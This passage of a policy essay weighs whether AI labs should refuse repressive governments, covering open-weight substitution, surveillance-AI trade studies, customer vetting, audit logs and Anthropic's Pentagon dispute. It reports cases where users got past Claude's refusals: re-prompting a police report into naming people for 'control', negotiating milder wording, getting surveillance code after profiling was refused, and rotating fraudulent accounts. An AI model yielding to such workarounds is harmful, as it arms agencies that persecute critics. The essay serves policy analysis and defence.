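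If Anthropic had refused the consultant at the start, the platform might have taken much longer to build or needed a team of programmers. Refusal therefore does the most good before a system exists. A later ban still has some effect because telephone networks change and software needs repairs, but the agency can keep using the old version while it looks for another model or programmer.

### Delay, cost and support

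Defenders of refusal can answer that even a temporary disadvantage is worth imposing. Suppose a closed model first becomes good enough for some task on 1 January, and open-weight models trail by 93 days. Refusal prevents an agency from using AI for that task until early April and makes no difference to it after that. Refusal therefore delays only the use of new abilities. Refusing today would not delay an agency's use of AI to summarise news articles, because models learned to do that years ago.

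A three-month lag can still matter a lot to one person, because an organiser may have left the country by then or an election may be over. AISI argues that the lag gives cyber defenders time to prepare. Exile groups could use it the same way if labs told them what the newest models can do.

The argument from cost is weaker. AISI estimated that one attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that got about as far. An attempt with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which did worse, cost $1.19.

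Running a large model privately requires substantial hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. If each parameter takes up half a byte, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, or at least 18 Nvidia H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A state can afford that, but a lone consultant probably cannot. The consultant could rent the model from a hosting company, which might see the work, or wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier models within a year.

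A refused government also goes without the lab's engineers, training and custom versions of its models. This probably hurts a ministry with few programmers more than a large intelligence service, but there is little evidence either way. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as a hedge for countries that depend on American AI. If friendly governments follow this advice, more contractors will learn to support such models, and refused governments will be able to hire them.

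A weaker model is not always safer. If it links an activist's account to the wrong person, the police may arrest that person instead of the activist.

### The trade in surveillance AI

Economists have studied whether AI strengthens autocracies and where autocracies buy it. Their work deals mainly with facial recognition, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) examined police purchases of facial recognition in China. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, the study used data on 9,267 episodes of unrest and nearly three million government contracts. Local police bought more of the technology in the three months after unrest. The economists could not simply compare places with more and less of the technology to test whether it worked, because police buy most where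 they expect trouble.

To get around this problem, the economists used weather that makes protests more likely, which the police cannot control. They found that such weather led to less unrest in places where the police had already acquired more AI. AI bought by other public bodies had no such effect, which suggests that the cause was police use rather than some general difference between places. The economists do not claim that China's political stability depends mainly on AI.

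In a second study, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2025), Beraja, Kao and colleagues collected 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. They started from a think tank's list of sources, used software to search for deals by other surveillance companies, and had people check the results. China had the most export deals (250), followed by the United States (215).

One study compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in other advanced technologies, such as robotics. After adjusting for distance and the size of the economies, exporters other than China were about 36 percentage points less likely to have a trade link with a given country in surveillance AI than in the other technologies. China was about 12 points more likely to have one. China's surveillance AI exports also leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 points, while American exports showed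 no clear lean. These governments were especially likely to buy from China in years of unrest.

The findings support both sides. A government that an American lab refuses can turn to an experienced Chinese industry. Refusal might strengthen that industry, because Chinese firms that won police contracts after unrest later produced more software and were three times as likely to begin exporting. But if the technology does suppress protest, keeping it from a government would do a lot of good wherever a lab could do so. On interest.co.nz, the economists call for tighter regulation of the trade, which would bind more sellers than one lab's refusal would.

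The trade data comes largely from public announcements, and American firms may not announce sales to embarrassing customers. The economists repeated their comparisons without the United States and got similar results. The imports coincided with a decline in democratic institutions but may not have caused it, since a government that has already decided on a crackdown may buy cameras as part of it.

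*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship* (Carter and Carter, 2025) tried to isolate the effect of technology transfers by the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei. For each country that received a transfer, the study used data from other countries to estimate what would have happened without it. The effect depended on the country's existing political institutions. An earlier version of the study, limited to Africa, found that the transfers helped autocracies with surveillance, internet shutdowns and targeted repression. In democracies they may have slightly reduced abuses, though that result was less certain. The published article also cites research that found no evidence that Chinese engagement in general fuels repression. The danger seems to come from particular technologies used by particular governments, which is a reason for labs to look closely at the customer.

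### Taking part in the harm

Some people would refuse even if the government could get an equally good model elsewhere. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George declines, a more enthusiastic chemist will take the job. Williams thought that George's own part in the work mattered in a way that a calculation of the results could not capture. A lab's engineers might likewise refuse to tune a model for the secret police, even if they expect a rival's engineers to do it.

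The UN Guiding Principles make no exception for a company whose competitor would have made the sale. If they did, each of three labs could excuse itself by pointing to the other two, even though the government would get nothing from them if all three refused. Open-weight models make a joint refusal less effective, because the government can download one anyway.

This reply is strong when a lab would be directly helping an abusive agency, but it does not show that refusal protects anyone. A lab that refuses on these grounds should say so, and not claim to have kept the capability from the government. The reply is a weaker reason not to sell an ordinary translation tool to a health ministry, because the lab's link to any abuse would be remote.

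### Where refusal is likely to matter

Refusal probably matters most for engineering. An agency that wants to connect telephone networks, identity registers and voice recognition needs a model that can handle a large and unfamiliar project. Closed models are much better than open-weight models at hard programming tasks, so labs should pay particular attention to surveillance contractors who want coding tools.

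Refusal may also keep a capability from a government when the work involves less common languages. Nobody has reported whether an open-weight model could have replaced Claude for Arabic in the Syrian case. Models have less text to learn from in Uyghur or in Bambara, a major language of Mali, so they could differ more in how well they handle those languages. Losing access would matter most to an agency watching a minority or a foreign community whose language its officers do not speak.

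Refusal limits some kinds of large-scale analysis more than others. Sorting a large collection of tweets by political attitude takes many simple judgements that each need little compute, and an open-weight model can probably make them well enough. Access to a frontier model helps more when an agency has to connect weak clues across many platforms about people who are careful about what they reveal.

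Refusal probably denies a government very little when the task is writing daily press briefings, standard reports or posts for fake accounts, or translating between major languages. Much of the work described in the labs' threat reports was of this kind.

A controlled experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers could give similar teams of investigators the same tasks, such as building part of a surveillance system or finding volunteers who had agreed to hide. Some teams would work without AI, some with the best open-weight model with its refusals removed, and some with a frontier model as customers get it. The difference between the last two groups in speed, accuracy and false accusations would show how much capability a refusal withholds. The researchers would need to include several less common languages and repeat the experiment after each major open-weight release. AISI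 and CAISI already test models together and could run it.

Labs could add evidence from real cases by jointly tracing what banned users do next. A ban achieved little if a surveillance team resumes work with another model within a week, but it did more than the substitution argument implies if the team needs six months or gives up on the project.

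## Whether a lab can know who its customer is and what it does

A lab has to recognise an abusive agency before it can refuse it. If the lab judges each use or sets conditions, it also has to find out what the customer does with the model. A licensing authority depends on sellers to report truthfully who is buying. Only a lab willing to serve everyone could do without this information. Banks and exporters have worked on this problem for decades, and their know-your-customer (KYC) checks are an obvious starting point for AI labs.

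### How banks and exporters check customers

A bank first checks that a customer exists and is who they claim to be, using a passport for an individual or registration documents for a company. It then looks for the company's beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. If a general owns a firm through a holding company, for example, the bank needs to identify the general. Anti-money-laundering rules commonly set the ownership threshold at about 25%.

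The bank also asks what the account is for, so it can compare the answer with later activity. If a dentist's account starts receiving transfers from an arms dealer, the bank needs an explanation. Some customers, such as senior foreign officials, get enhanced checks from the start because they have more opportunity to take bribes. Banks repeat their checks over time. Clifford Chance's *US Commerce Department Announces Long Anticipated Export Control Enforcement Warning* (2024) reports that the Commerce Department advised banks to look for export risks when they take on a customer and again in regular risk reviews.

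Under *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, guidance from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an exporter who sees nothing unusual can generally rely on what the customer says. An exporter who sees a red flag must inquire. The exporter may go ahead if the answers explain the red flag, but otherwise should drop the deal or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a licence application. An exporter who goes ahead with the red flag unexplained may be treated as having known about any violation.

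BIS lists 29 red flags. Many are simple mismatches, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. Others are behaviours, such as being reluctant to discuss the end use, knowing little about the product or declining routine installation and training. A new customer is also suspicious if it shares senior managers with a company on the Entity List, because the listed company may be continuing its business under another name.

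The guidance also warns exporters not to "self-blind", for instance by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing the end use. What one employee knows can count as the company's knowledge, so staff need a way to raise concerns with senior officials. Davis Polk, a law firm, describes a similar standard for banks, under which wilful blindness or awareness that a violation is highly probable can count as knowledge.

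### The same steps for an AI model

Each step has an equivalent for a lab.

| Step | Question for a bank or exporter | Question for a lab |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Does this person or company exist? | Which agency and which office will use the account? |
| Beneficial owner | Who owns or controls the company? | Does a state own or direct it, and who are its clients? |
| Stated purpose | What is the account or product for? | Whose data will the model process, and who will get the results? |
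| Red flags | Does the customer's behaviour fit its business? | Do the prompts and code fit the stated project? |
| Enhanced checks | Does the customer hold high office or pose another special risk? | Is it a police force, an intelligence service or a surveillance contractor? |
| Refresh | Have the owners or activities changed? | Has the agency gained new powers, new data or a new parent ministry? |

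A lab could easily apply several of BIS's red flags to its own customers. A marketing firm that wants help decoding mobile-network call records resembles BIS's example of a bakery that orders lasers. A surveillance vendor that will not name its government client resembles a distributor that orders equipment normally customised for the final user. Anthropic found that S2T's developer was building systems under several brand names, so a lab would do better to check who runs a vendor than to search for the vendor's name.

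Exporters have no duty to verify if they see no red flags. This rule fits consumer accounts poorly because a new subscriber reveals so little that nothing suspicious may appear before the first prompt. The consultant in Mali, for example, would probably have looked like any other software developer.

Zero data retention raises a problem similar to the self-blinding that BIS's guidance warns against, although the guidance does not cover this setting. A law firm may want it to protect clients, but a lab that offers it to an interior ministry with a record of abuse is arranging not to learn how the ministry uses the model. Labs still have a commercial reason to offer it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that requiring 30-day retention "carries real costs for us with customers".

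### What labs ask for now

According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual asked to verify their identity must show a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Someone verifying an organisation must also provide its legal name, address and registration number. A contractor, Persona Identities, collects and holds the images. Anthropic can view them when necessary, for example to review an appeal, but does not keep copies.

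These documents cover only the identity step. The published list does not include information about an organisation's owners, clients or plans for the model. Under Anthropic's commercial terms, business customers must help it verify how they use Claude, so it can ask for more, but it has not published a standard set of questions.

Anthropic is introducing ID checks for "a few use cases" that it does not specify. Techzine reported that the July 2026 privacy policy behind them covered the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business subscriptions, and did not explain when Anthropic would ask for ID. According to the company's threat report, Anthropic can demand ID when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to provide it.

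A bank, by contrast, identifies customers before opening an account. Anthropic's approach spares most users an intrusive check, but an agency whose use raises no suspicion may never have to identify itself.

Labs vet customers before giving them access to a few sensitive capabilities. DW reported in June that Anthropic was mostly restricting Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Anthropic wants a similar restriction in biology. It concluded from several cases of risky research that the only safe way to offer frontier biological capabilities is through "trusted user programs", because software cannot reliably detect a scientist's intentions. It says other labs have taken similar steps.

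A trusted-access programme for surveillance-related work would need a different admission test from one for biology. In biology, a researcher's post at a respected institute usually gives some reassurance. A state security bureau can also prove that it is a genuine institution, but its identity may be the reason the lab should refuse it. Reviewers would have to examine the bureau's conduct as well as verify its identity.

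Intermediaries have some duties too, such as those in OpenAI's November rules for services that connect users to its models. The US government's rules for cloud providers, including the November rule on remote computing, deal mainly with computing power. Under one of BIS's red flags, providers that help a foreign company train certain advanced models should ask whether the company plans to export the result, but this red flag depends on a classification that BIS has since repealed. None of this would require a cloud company to identify a police officer who rents a finished model.

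### Customers behind other customers

The largest known failures of labs' account checks involve Chinese AI companies that copied Claude's abilities through distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts:

3,000,000 ÷ 3,500 ≈ 860 exchanges per account per day

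That is about one every 100 seconds, a rate that a legitimate customer's coding agent could also reach. A lab that looked at each account separately could therefore miss the campaign. Anthropic found and banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but the traffic quickly moved to another. The company now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning them one at a time.

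A repressive agency is harder to find this way because it needs few accounts. It could build a national surveillance platform with an amount of traffic that would be negligible in a distillation campaign. The Iranian units that extended the Arman system had 16 accounts, and the Malian consultant had a single subscription.

In some cases the lab and the user did not know about each other. Anthropic found that two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, had forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. One person, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model when they uploaded records about one individual from a camera archive and asked whether that individual was behaving abnormally. Engineers working on a case-management system for a city police bureau thought they were using DeepSeek. Their tool used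 national ID numbers to compare people's movements with police records.

These users had never signed up with Anthropic or agreed to its usage policy, so the company could not have screened them beforehand. It learned about them only because it was investigating Moonshot and DeepSeek for distillation.

Verifying a customer does not establish who is using the account. Criminals who broke into one company used its stolen access key to attack other organisations with Claude for about three weeks. A ban may not keep a customer out for long. In May 2026 Anthropic shut down a platform that gave researchers in unsupported countries covert access to Claude, including virologists with links to military institutions. The operator was back within days, and the researchers kept reaching Claude through partners that had zero data retention.

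Anthropic also had no way to apply the June order on foreign nationals when it arrived, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic 'abruptly disables' Fable 5 and Mythos 5 following US government order*. Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems that called the models. In these cases Anthropic's customer was the company, but the order applied to individual employees Anthropic might not know about.

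Collecting passports could solve that problem, but it would do little to protect civil society, because an exile and the officer pursuing them often have the same nationality.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) recommends that chip sellers use software to search corporate filings for hidden links to restricted companies. It also suggests comparing a customer's declared use with public evidence of its business, which cloud providers could also do if export rules covered them. But it rates the ownership search as only moderately effective and the comparison as weak. The ownership search also works only before a sale, so it cannot show what the customer does afterwards.

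Even an in-person visit can fail. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment alleging that people affiliated with the server maker Super Micro deceived inspectors at a data centre. They argue that an imperfect check is still worthwhile if it makes evasion more expensive. That standard is sensible, since a check that a company of Alibaba's size can afford to evade might stop a small surveillance contractor. Labs could test this by publishing how many suspicious users abandon their accounts when asked for ID.

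### What Claude refused and what it built

If an agency gets past the account checks, the model may still refuse to help. Claude turned down some of the most openly abusive requests described in Anthropic's 2026 report. It declined requests from the China-based operator who was recruiting informants in Syria for help with covert interrogation and for fake personas on a large scale. It also refused the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiling and propaganda. In the case of the election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia, it identified one document as material for political defamation.

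The refusals often did not hold. Claude rejected a Chinese police student's request for a weekly "stability maintenance" report, but after further prompting it wrote the guidance that named ten people for "control". In a related case, it complied across many sessions without any intervention. The developers of the election platform negotiated milder wording and kept building. Claude was also inconsistent between customers. It refused the China-based recruiter's request for large-scale personas but wrote posts in four languages for S2T's probable fake personas.

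The biggest gap was in handling requests for software. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards let through many of the Iranian units' requests for surveillance tools, even though Claude had refused to do the profiling itself. Those refusals achieve little if Claude will build a system that does the profiling.

A programming request usually reveals less about its purpose than a request for a finished dossier. A database with fields for name, phone number, address and last contact could hold a clinic's patients, a shop's customers or a police watch list. Code that finds duplicate patient records is much like code that links a protester's two phone numbers. The difference may be in the data, which the customer can add after the model has written the code. Large projects also consist of many small tasks, and a request to fix a slow search page is harmless by itself.

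The same problem arises outside coding. In one fraud case, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. The company's instructions to Claude resembled those for an ordinary role-playing product, and Anthropic says that no single exchange showed the deception or the charges to users. A monitor that compares many conversations is more likely to notice such a scheme.

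But some of the requests Claude fulfilled were not especially ambiguous. The unit extending Arman gave Claude the source code of a system that kept files on people's beliefs. The Malian consultant had it remove a warrant check from software that wrote intelligence files. A human engineer should have asked questions in both cases, and it is reasonable to expect a model to do the same.

Anthropic's biology classifier, a separate program that screens requests, works well for known pathogens because the target is narrow and specialists can describe in advance which information is dangerous. It blocked a grant application for making the chikungunya virus more dangerous, but let through most of the work in two cases about novel toxins, which it was not designed to cover. Surveillance is closer to the toxin cases, since the same database or translation can be useful or abusive depending on who has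 it.

Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate how often its safeguards fail, because the company does not publish how many surveillance requests Claude received or refused. A report on notable cases is also unlikely to include a user who gave up after one refusal. The surveillance cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not Fable or Mythos. Fable's stronger safeguards concentrate on areas such as cyber attacks, so they may not be much better at blocking a request for a police database.

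### What the checks cost dissidents

Monitoring also catches innocent people. Suppose a lab has one million accounts, and repressive agencies run 100 of them. A monitor catches 90% of the agencies' accounts and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others. It produces 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones:

90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Eleven of every twelve alerts would therefore concern someone else. Many of these people would probably be journalists, researchers and activists, because they write about the same protests, prisoners and police units as the agencies do. Anthropic had a similar result in biology when it searched 30 days of activity associated with adversarial states' institutions. Most of the roughly 35 research projects it found were ordinary civilian science.

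A false alert could lead a stranger to read the names of a dissident's sources. Limits on which staff may read flagged conversations reduce this risk, but stored conversations can still leak, or a court can order the lab to hand them over. Investigations can also expose people who never chose to use the lab's models. Xiaomi, another Chinese company, replayed data through Claude that included names, contact details and other sensitive information from hundreds of its own users.

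A lab can limit the damage by storing less. It could keep an alert and the few messages that caused it, delete the rest quickly and require a second person to approve any wider search. This would make slow misuse harder to detect, since the evidence might be spread over months. Longer storage is a fair condition of access for an agency with a record of abuse, but imposing it on every consumer would expose many more people for a much smaller benefit.

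Identity checks could also expose activists who write under false names. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are and does not train models on it, but it may have to disclose the data in response to valid legal demands. A government could try to get an activist's real name through the courts or by breaking into the contractor's systems.

Others would fail the check. Anthropic requires an unexpired physical document issued by a government, so a government that refuses to renew an exile's passport could make it harder for that person to use Claude, at least until another country issues them papers. Anthropic also does not accept temporary paper IDs, and asylum seekers may have only temporary documents.

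Gizmodo described a wider fear, after the June order, that companies under government pressure might make people prove their identity before using important online tools. Some people speculated that Anthropic could use its new checks to admit only US citizens. Anthropic may have no such plan, but once it has a system for checking passports, a government can order it to use that system in new ways.

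A rights organisation could verify its identity with the lab and share its account with activists whose names it keeps private. The lab would then know the organisation but not the people using the account, much as with a company or a reseller. That risk may be acceptable with a well-known group that has something to lose, and the lab could limit the account to writing, translation and research.

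### Audit logs and outside auditors

When a government runs a model on a classified network or its own machines, a lab may see almost nothing after installation. The lab can still build in a log that stays with the customer. For each request, the log could record the time, officer, case number, legal authority, prompt and answer. An inspector could then check whether the police had a warrant each time they used the model to summarise someone's messages.

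The agency controls the machine, so it could tamper with the log. Standard cryptographic methods can make tampering easier to detect. Each entry can include a short digital fingerprint of the one before it, so that if a record is deleted or changed, the fingerprints no longer match. The agency could still rewrite the whole log without detection, unless someone outside it regularly receives a copy of the latest fingerprint. The fingerprint does not reveal what the officers wrote, so the agency could share it without disclosing secrets.

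Even a complete log can contain false entries, because an officer can invent a case number. A technician can also install a second model that has no log. The agency behind Lakana 360 would also have had little use for a log field for recording legal authority. Logs are most useful where an inspector has the power to question officers and compare the entries with court records.

Outside auditors could check the lab as well as the customer. Avellar and Grunewald propose that accredited auditors review whether chip exporters have properly checked their customers, though BIS has no accreditation system for such auditors yet. An auditor could sample a lab's government and contractor accounts and look at what the lab asked, which red flags its staff noticed and who decided to continue. This would also discourage self-blinding, because the lab would have to explain why it had not asked an obvious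 question.

Auditing a security agency is harder, because the auditor needs both clearance to see secret work and independence from the government that grants the clearance. In a democracy, a parliamentary committee or a data-protection authority may have both. A state that jails its critics may have no such body. If a lab cannot see how such an agency uses its model, and cannot find anyone independent who can, the lab has only the agency's word that it is keeping to the terms and should not install a general-purpose model there.

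## What counts as a record, and whether allies and the home government are judged by it

Once a lab knows which agency wants its model, it has to find out how that agency treats critics. No public register lists every police force that has spied on reporters or hunted exiles, so the lab has to piece together a record from sources that others compiled for their own purposes.

### Where the evidence comes from

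| Source | What it measures | Usual lag | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country indices | How free people are inside a country | Up to about a year | Experts' judgement, and one score for the whole state |
| Freedom House's count of transnational repression | Physical acts against people abroad | Some months after the year ends | Misses online abuse and unreported cases |
| US State Department human rights reports | Abuses in each foreign country in a calendar year | Several months | American foreign policy, and no report on the United States |
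| UN findings | Breaches of international human rights law | Often years | Powerful states can deny access and lobby against a finding |
| Court judgments | Whether a particular act took place | Usually years | Covers only victims who can bring a case |
| Forensic reports | Traces of spyware on particular devices | Months to years | Covers only people who have their devices checked |

Country indices are the quickest to use. The best known is *Freedom in the World*, from the American rights organisation Freedom House. Its analysts score each country from zero to four on 25 questions about political rights and civil liberties, for a maximum of 100. A lab can treat a low score as a sign that an application needs a closer look, but the score doesn't identify which ministry was responsible for any spying and hardly reflects what a government does to people in exile.

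Freedom House counts attacks on exiles separately. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan (2026), in *Collaboration and Resistance*, list 126 new incidents in 2025 and 1,375 since 2014. They found that at least 54 governments had tried to silence dissidents abroad. But they count only direct, physical incidents, mostly detentions and unlawful deportations, so the deepfakes and dossiers in the labs' threat reports would not appear. A government that harassed its exiles only online could have no incidents listed.

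The numbers are also a poor way to rank governments. In February 2025 Thailand deported 40 Uyghur men to China. If Freedom House counted each man as an incident, as its total of 48 unlawful deportations suggests, this one operation produced almost a third of the year's cases:

40 ÷ 126 ≈ 32%

Many other cases never reach the database. Freedom House linked 11 incidents in 2025 to Interpol, the organisation through which national police forces share information and requests for arrest. In 2024, according to the law firm GYH (2026), Interpol's own review body found 322 cases in which a country's data broke the rules or the country refused to help check it. Some of these probably had nothing to do with politics, but the gap is very large. Freedom House also leaves out people whose fate it could not establish after the United States deported them, including dozens of asylum seekers sent back to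 Iran.

In its 2020 guidance, the State Department told sellers to consult its annual human rights reports, which were then detailed. In August 2025 the Trump administration published a much shorter edition, covering 2024, that dropped whole sections, including the one on government corruption. The previous edition had described reports of torture and unlawful killings in El Salvador. In the new one, the department said it had found no credible reports of significant abuses there, at a time when El Salvador had been jailing people the United States deported. The department also criticized several European allies more harshly than before, mainly over limits on speech.

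The department said it had removed repetition and made the reports easier to read. Human rights groups accused it of protecting its friends. Brevity does not explain the new verdict on El Salvador, though shorter reports could be an improvement. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan describe the persecution of human rights defenders there. They also describe Interpol notices against two Salvadoran lawyers in Spain, which UN experts connected to the lawyers' human rights work. A lab can still use the older editions for older abuses, but it should check the newer ones against other sources.

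UN findings have more authority but can take years. China began detaining Uyghurs on a mass scale in about 2017. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China's actions might amount to crimes against humanity. Two months later, the Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17 against debating the office's assessment. A lab should therefore read the experts' findings and not wait for governments to endorse them.

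Courts and forensic researchers can get closer to identifying the agency responsible, although few exiled journalists could afford a case like the one heard by the High Court in London. In 2021 the court published its finding that people acting for the ruler of Dubai, his emirate or the UAE had hacked the phones of his former wife, Princess Haya, and her lawyers. A Citizen Lab researcher had found traces of the Pegasus spyware, and the judge then decided who was behind it on the civil standard of proof, under which a claim succeeds if it is more likely than not to be true.

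A lab also has its own evidence. Anthropic attributed an influence operation to Emirati officials with high confidence, and it would be strange to ignore that finding if another part of the same government applied for access. Before refusing an agency, a lab could reasonably look for two independent sources, at least one of which identifies the agency or its direct superiors. If the lab waited for a conviction, it would serve many agencies for years after the evidence against them became strong.

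### Judging individual units

The United States already has a method for judging security agencies one at a time. The two Leahy laws, one covering State Department assistance and the other Defense Department assistance, date from the late 1990s. They bar assistance to a foreign security unit if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights. In practice, officials look mainly for torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance and rape by people acting in an official role.

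Staff at the local US embassy usually start the check. They search for the unit and its commander in government files, press reports and the work of rights groups, and officials in Washington then review the case further. "Credible information" can be much weaker than the proof a court would require. If officials find such information about one battalion, that battalion may lose its training while another in the same army keeps receiving it.

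A lab could copy much of this. It could require each contract to name the office that will use the model, then check that office, its commander and its parent agency. But the lab would need a broader definition of abuse than the Leahy test, which could clear a cyber police unit that compiles files on bishops but has never tortured anyone. The definition should also cover spying on people or harassing them because of their journalism, religion or peaceful politics.

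A ministry can get around a unit-based test, as it can the Entity List, by setting up a new office with no record. The Leahy laws cover assistance but not ordinary commercial sales, so a government that fails the test can often still buy with its own money.

The laws have been weakest when applied to allies. In 2024 the State Department found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations before the war in Gaza began. It decided that four had dealt with the abuses adequately and later cleared the fifth, the Netzah Yehuda battalion, so none lost assistance. Former officials said that Israeli cases went through a slower process that required more senior approval. The department denied applying a double standard. Private sellers can act independently of such decisions, as Microsoft did when it withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in 2025.

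### How old a record may be

A simple cut-off date would work badly because evidence takes a long time to emerge. Suppose a lab looks back five years, and abuses usually take three years to surface. The lab would mostly see abuses from three to five years ago and miss more recent ones. It would be safer to count the five years from when independent observers agree that the abuse has stopped.

Time alone is also weak evidence of reform, since an agency may have stopped spying on critics only because it has already silenced them. The State Department's Leahy law lifts its ban on aid to a unit if the foreign government is taking effective steps to bring the responsible members to justice. A lab could ask whether the government has admitted the abuse, punished those who ordered it, changed the rules that allowed it and given victims a way to complain.

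In Poland, for example, the security services used Pegasus against opposition politicians under a government that lost power after the 2023 election. The next government disclosed that the services had used the spyware on 578 people, not all of them improperly, and opened investigations. A lab could take that as a real break with the past, though some of the same officers may still work in the services. The lab might begin with a narrow product and widen access after a year or two.

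Extra checks are a poor substitute for reform. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Interpol introduced new checks on Russia's requests. Gorokhovskaia and Vaughan cite leaked documents showing that Interpol still approved 90% of them, and that about half of the people who complained got the requests against them removed. A clean record can also go out of date. Freedom House added six governments to its list in 2025, including those of Kenya and Georgia.

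### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A lab's standard for foreign agencies is fair only if the lab is willing to apply it to its own government. The best-documented test is Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, which followed a close partnership. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection.

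Law enforcement agencies were less satisfied. In September 2025, officials complained that Anthropic's ban on domestic surveillance was vague, and they suspected the company of enforcing it selectively for political reasons. The complaint about vagueness is fair, because a police force needs to know in advance which investigations a supplier will support.

That autumn the Department of War asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions for a new platform, GenAI.mil, and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack people without human control. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such weapons. The company also argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address.

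The Pentagon was pressing four leading labs to accept the same standard, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would label the company a supply-chain risk to national security and stop its partners from working with it, or might treat the company as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

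Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence. Formal designations followed in early March. On 4 March Under Secretary Emil Michael, whose memorandum supplied the justification for the designations, emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a contract.

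Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might alter or disable Claude during an operation. He feared this partly because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude for a sensitive mission abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that press reports in the court file identify the mission as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designations, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

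### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. The law at issue in California covers the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had punished Anthropic for publicly criticising them, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had no real reason to expect sabotage. The department could choose another supplier, but it could not try to cut the company off from the whole defence industry. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

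The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader because it covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product in a way that denies its use. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., declined in April to suspend the designation under this law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk" and gave more weight to the military's needs during an active conflict.

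On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic had noble intentions but held that the law does not require a bad motive. Anthropic has no remote "kill switch", but it shapes how each new version of Claude behaves, and the military cannot keep using old versions forever. Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law to cover deceptive acts such as sabotage, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. The decision lets the Pentagon continue removing Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

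The different definitions explain part of the conflict between the rulings, but the judges also disagreed about motive. Lin concluded that the government was retaliating against speech. The appeals court thought the government was responding to the refusal of a contract term it considered essential. The appeals court's view is more worrying for other labs, because under it a lab could be polite, honest and silent in public and still be excluded for refusing a term.

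On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues in its petition that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive.

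Other companies have signed contracts with the Pentagon. OpenAI's excludes mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Council on Foreign Relations essay *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* questions how OpenAI would enforce these limits. OpenAI has the right to end the contract but does not expect to need it, and using it would take some courage after what happened to Anthropic. The Pentagon has also made agreements with seven major technology companies to bring AI into classified systems, according to an Associated Press report described by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

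### Who should define lawful use

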